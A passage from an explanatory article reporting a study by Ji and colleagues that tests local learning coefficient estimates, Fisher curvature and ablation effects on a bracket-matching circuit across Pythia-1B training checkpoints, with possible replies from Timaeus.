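A stronger pull doesn't solve the problem. To keep the weights within about 5% of their typical size, γ would have to be around 700,000. The gradient would then have almost no influence, and the draws would come from the prior, the Gaussian distribution that the pull would produce by itself. They would no longer depend on the loss, which the method needs to decide which settings are likely. Ji and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot confine the draws to the region by tuning the chain and have to impose it explicitly.

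Their results with the weak pull also show how such an estimate can mislead. They ran that sampler on the whole model at every checkpoint. The draws usually wrecked the model, so the loss after sampling varied much less across checkpoints than the loss before it. The estimate therefore rose when the model improved, and its correlation with the loss before sampling was −0.99. The correlation was much weaker after step 2,000, but anyone looking at the early part of the curve could have mistaken falling loss for growing complexity.

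These distances don't apply directly to the published estimates for Pythia, because Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive sampler and different settings. But their estimates were in the hundreds with nβ at 30, so their sampler evidently left Ji's region too. By the estimator's formula, an estimate of 100 at that setting means the draws raised the loss by 3.3 nats on average, more than thirty times the change allowed in that region.

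### Measuring inside the region

The alternative is to change the parameters by controlled amounts and check the predictions after each change. For 33 components (the 26 in the circuit and seven others chosen at random), Ji and colleagues drew 128 random directions and moved the parameters both ways along each, at eight distances. They measured distance relative to the typical weight in the same matrix. At a distance of 0.025, every draw stayed inside the region for 99.96% of component-checkpoint pairs. At 0.2, this was true of only 52%.

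Inside the region, the landscape is almost exactly quadratic. The average change in predictions typically differed from the Fisher approximation by 0.04% at a distance of 0.025, and by only 2.5% at 0.2. An LLC estimate near these parameters therefore reflects almost only curvature, so the researchers could rely on the Fisher spectrum, which they computed for all 22,176 pairs of component and checkpoint.

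The formula for parabolas can be used with the spectrum to calculate the estimate at any setting. When the ratio nβ/γ is small, the estimate is proportional to half the sum of all the curvatures, which the researchers call the Fisher trace. A few very steep directions can dominate this sum. When the ratio is large, the estimate becomes a count of constrained directions, which comes closest to the theoretical LLC.

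The count never settled, however. Between ratios of 10⁴ and 10⁶, each tenfold increase in the ratio multiplied the count by about four, and it kept growing beyond that. The curvatures form a continuous range, with no gap separating the directions that matter from the rest, so no setting yields a natural value for λ. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes a related objection to applying singular learning theory: the theory's approximation becomes exact with unlimited data, but in a network with very many parameters its error can be enormous for any finite amount of data. Direct sampling could not test the count at its highest settings because the chains failed their convergence checks there, so the count rests on the curvature formula alone.

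### A trend shared by the whole model

The Fisher trace typically fell by a factor of 9.4 during training and rose again late, and nearly all components followed this pattern together. The rank correlation between the curves of two components, which compares only the order of their values, was typically 0.91 for the Fisher trace and 0.47 for ablation effects.

The researchers compared each component's Fisher trace with the effect of zeroing that component, measured as a KL divergence on the same strings. Two curves can correlate just because both rise or fall over the same period, so the researchers compared changes from one checkpoint to the next. They also controlled for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the 144 components, with a median of 0.51 across all of them.

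The Fisher trace mainly shows when components in general start to matter more. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation curve with the median curve of all components, the correlation was still 0.50. With the curve of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. The trace is somewhat specific to each component, since most components fit their own curve better than the typical curve of another component. But it barely distinguished circuit components from the others, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.49.

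A further experiment helps explain the shared trend. The researchers combined weights from earlier and later checkpoints in hybrid models to separate the causes of each change in a component's Fisher trace. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier layers for 35%, and the remaining weights, most of them in later layers, for 44%. The late rise came almost entirely from changes in what the components received, while changes in their own weights would have lowered the trace. A researcher who saw one head's trace rise could easily conclude that the head had changed, when the change was mostly elsewhere in the network.

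Another quantity, the gain Fisher, measures how strongly the predictions respond when a component's output becomes slightly larger or smaller. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. Ji and colleagues see the gain Fisher as a measure of a component's role that does not require choosing a replacement value. But shrinking an output slightly is the first step towards zeroing it, so the correlation mostly shows that small and complete ablations rank components alike. It is therefore weak evidence that the shape of the loss reveals something new.

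### The count misses the growth of the circuit

The count of constrained directions is more specific to each component than the Fisher trace is, as a refined LLC should be. Changes in the count correlated at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at only 0.13 with the median curve.

But the correlation comes almost entirely from the 118 components outside the circuit, where it was 0.47. Among the 26 in the circuit, it was 0.09. The difference appeared within heads and within MLP layers, so it is not due to the mixture of the two. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the task already constrains, as when s grows in the model sθ. This raises the Fisher trace but barely changes the count.

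This weakens the case for using the LLC to monitor training. The quantity closest to the theoretical LLC was the least informative about the components that perform the computation, so a researcher tracking it could miss a circuit that was growing stronger. In the small transformer, refined LLCs had separated heads by role, but Wang and colleagues used a setting that mainly counts steep directions. Their result doesn't show that a count with a very low threshold would work as well.

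### Heads that share a job

Measuring the landscape one component at a time can also understate a component's importance when others can compensate for it, the same problem that backup heads cause for ablation. At step 32,000, zeroing all eight heads of layer 0 together lowered the contrast by 2.80, while zeroing them one at a time lowered it by a total of only 0.08. Apparently the model could do without any one head as long as the others remained. By the end of training the two figures were 1.56 and 1.33, so the heads had become much less interchangeable.

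Changes in the sum of the eight heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of removing them together (0.03). For parabolas, the LLC estimate of a group is at most the sum of its members' estimates, and it is lower if changes in one member can offset changes in another. At the final checkpoint, the group's estimate was 5.8% below the sum. But at step 32,000, when the heads were far more interchangeable, it was only about 2% below. That difference is hard to distinguish from sampling error, so the gap doesn't work as a test for redundancy.

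Ji and colleagues had more success with pairs of components. They measured how far the response to changing two components together departs from anything the separate responses could produce, and compared this with the part of a joint ablation's effect that the separate ablations don't explain. The median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. The effect is small but repeatable. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the circuit, because 28 of the 43 circuit pairs consist of layer-0 heads.

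### A variable that only the nonlocal estimate tracked

One result favours the standard sampler. To match brackets, a model can use the distance back to the most recent bracket that is still open. In the version with two bracket types, a probe on layer 2 predicted this distance with an R² of 0.03 before training and 0.68 by the end, so the network had learned to represent it. Nesting depth is a poorer marker of learning, because a probe could already predict it from the randomly initialised network with an R² of 0.86.

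Ji and colleagues compared the growth of the distance variable, in the version with four bracket types, with each of their measures. The estimate from plain SGLD with the weak pull, whose draws left the region entirely, correlated with this growth at 0.46 after corrections for loss, weight size and training step. The local measures had weaker correlations, at −0.23 for the Fisher trace, 0.09 for the count and 0.13 for the gain Fisher.

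Draws outside the region can therefore carry information that curvature lacks, even though they do not estimate the LLC as the theory defines it. Part of that information seems to be how fast the loss rises beyond the parabola, since a separate measure of this departure correlated with the SGLD estimate at 0.50. However, that measure followed a trend shared by the whole model and did not identify the components with the largest effects.

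There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. First, changes in the estimate between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02 with changes in the distance variable, so the estimate followed a slow rise but not the individual steps by which the variable formed. Second, noise of a fixed size disturbs small weights more than large ones, and correcting for weight size lowered the overall correlation from 0.61 to 0.46. In the version with two bracket types, the corrected correlation was only 0.24.

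### From synthetic strings to natural text

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of all 144 components with a sampler that accepts or rejects every proposed move, and these chains passed their convergence checks. The ranking of components by this estimate had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by ablation effect. Agreement was closer among MLP layers (0.80) than among heads (0.51). At the setting used, the estimate is almost equivalent to the Fisher trace, a measure of curvature (correlation 0.997), so the 0.64 correlation in effect compares curvature with ablation.

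When the researchers used brackets in natural text instead, the correlation fell to 0.16. Among heads alone it was −0.18, so heads with tightly constrained parameters were, if anything, slightly less important. The researchers note that they had identified the circuit only on synthetic strings, but that can't explain the fall, because this comparison doesn't use the circuit. It ranks all 144 components twice on the same text.

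The small sample may be part of the explanation, since the natural text contained only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic strings. The result also depends on the choice of units. In the main analysis, large weights could move further than small ones. When the researchers let every weight move by the same absolute amount, the correlation was 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. The correlation still falls, but 0.56 would support a much more favourable conclusion than 0.16, and the theory doesn't specify which units to use. The choice makes no difference in the limit that defines λ, but it does affect the results at the finite settings researchers can actually use.

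Ablation and the LLC estimate rank components similarly on synthetic strings but not on natural text. The crudeness of ablation does not explain the disagreement, because shrinking a component's output by just 1% gave a correlation of 0.19 on natural text, hardly better than removing the component completely. An ablation moves the output in one direction, whereas the LLC estimate averages over all the directions in which the parameters can move.

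It is also unclear how much the natural-text figure concerns brackets, because the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary. For a panel of 18 components, the researchers repeated the estimate with a divergence that covers only the choice among the four closing brackets. This typically left 68% of the estimate on synthetic strings, but it left less than 0.1% on natural text, even though the model matched brackets better on natural text, with 83.6% accuracy. Nearly all of what the disturbed parameters changed on natural text was therefore something other than which bracket to close.

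### Limits of the comparison and possible replies

These results come from one training run of one model on one synthetic task. The researchers repeated the main measurements on new strings and obtained nearly identical curves, but the same program generated those strings. They did not repeat the study in a smaller Pythia model, so the results cannot show whether the landscape and the interventions agree less as models grow. Pythia-1B is also only partly skilled at nesting, and a model that had mastered it might have a more sharply defined circuit.

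Timaeus does not appear to have published a reply by early December 2026. In its earlier work, Urdshals and colleagues conceded part of the criticism. They said the main limitations of their approach were that the estimates are sensitive to settings and probably differ from the true values. They could still point out that their estimates correlate with how far the Pythia models can be compressed. The estimates may describe the model at a larger scale than the theory's definition does. The result on the distance variable suggests that a measure can be useful at that scale, but it would need its own justification because the theorems about λ do not cover it.

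They could also object that Ji and colleagues tested plain SGLD, not the adaptive sampler that Timaeus now prefers. That objection would be easy to check by running the adaptive sampler at its published settings on the same bracket circuit and recording the estimate, how far the weights move, and how much the predictions change.
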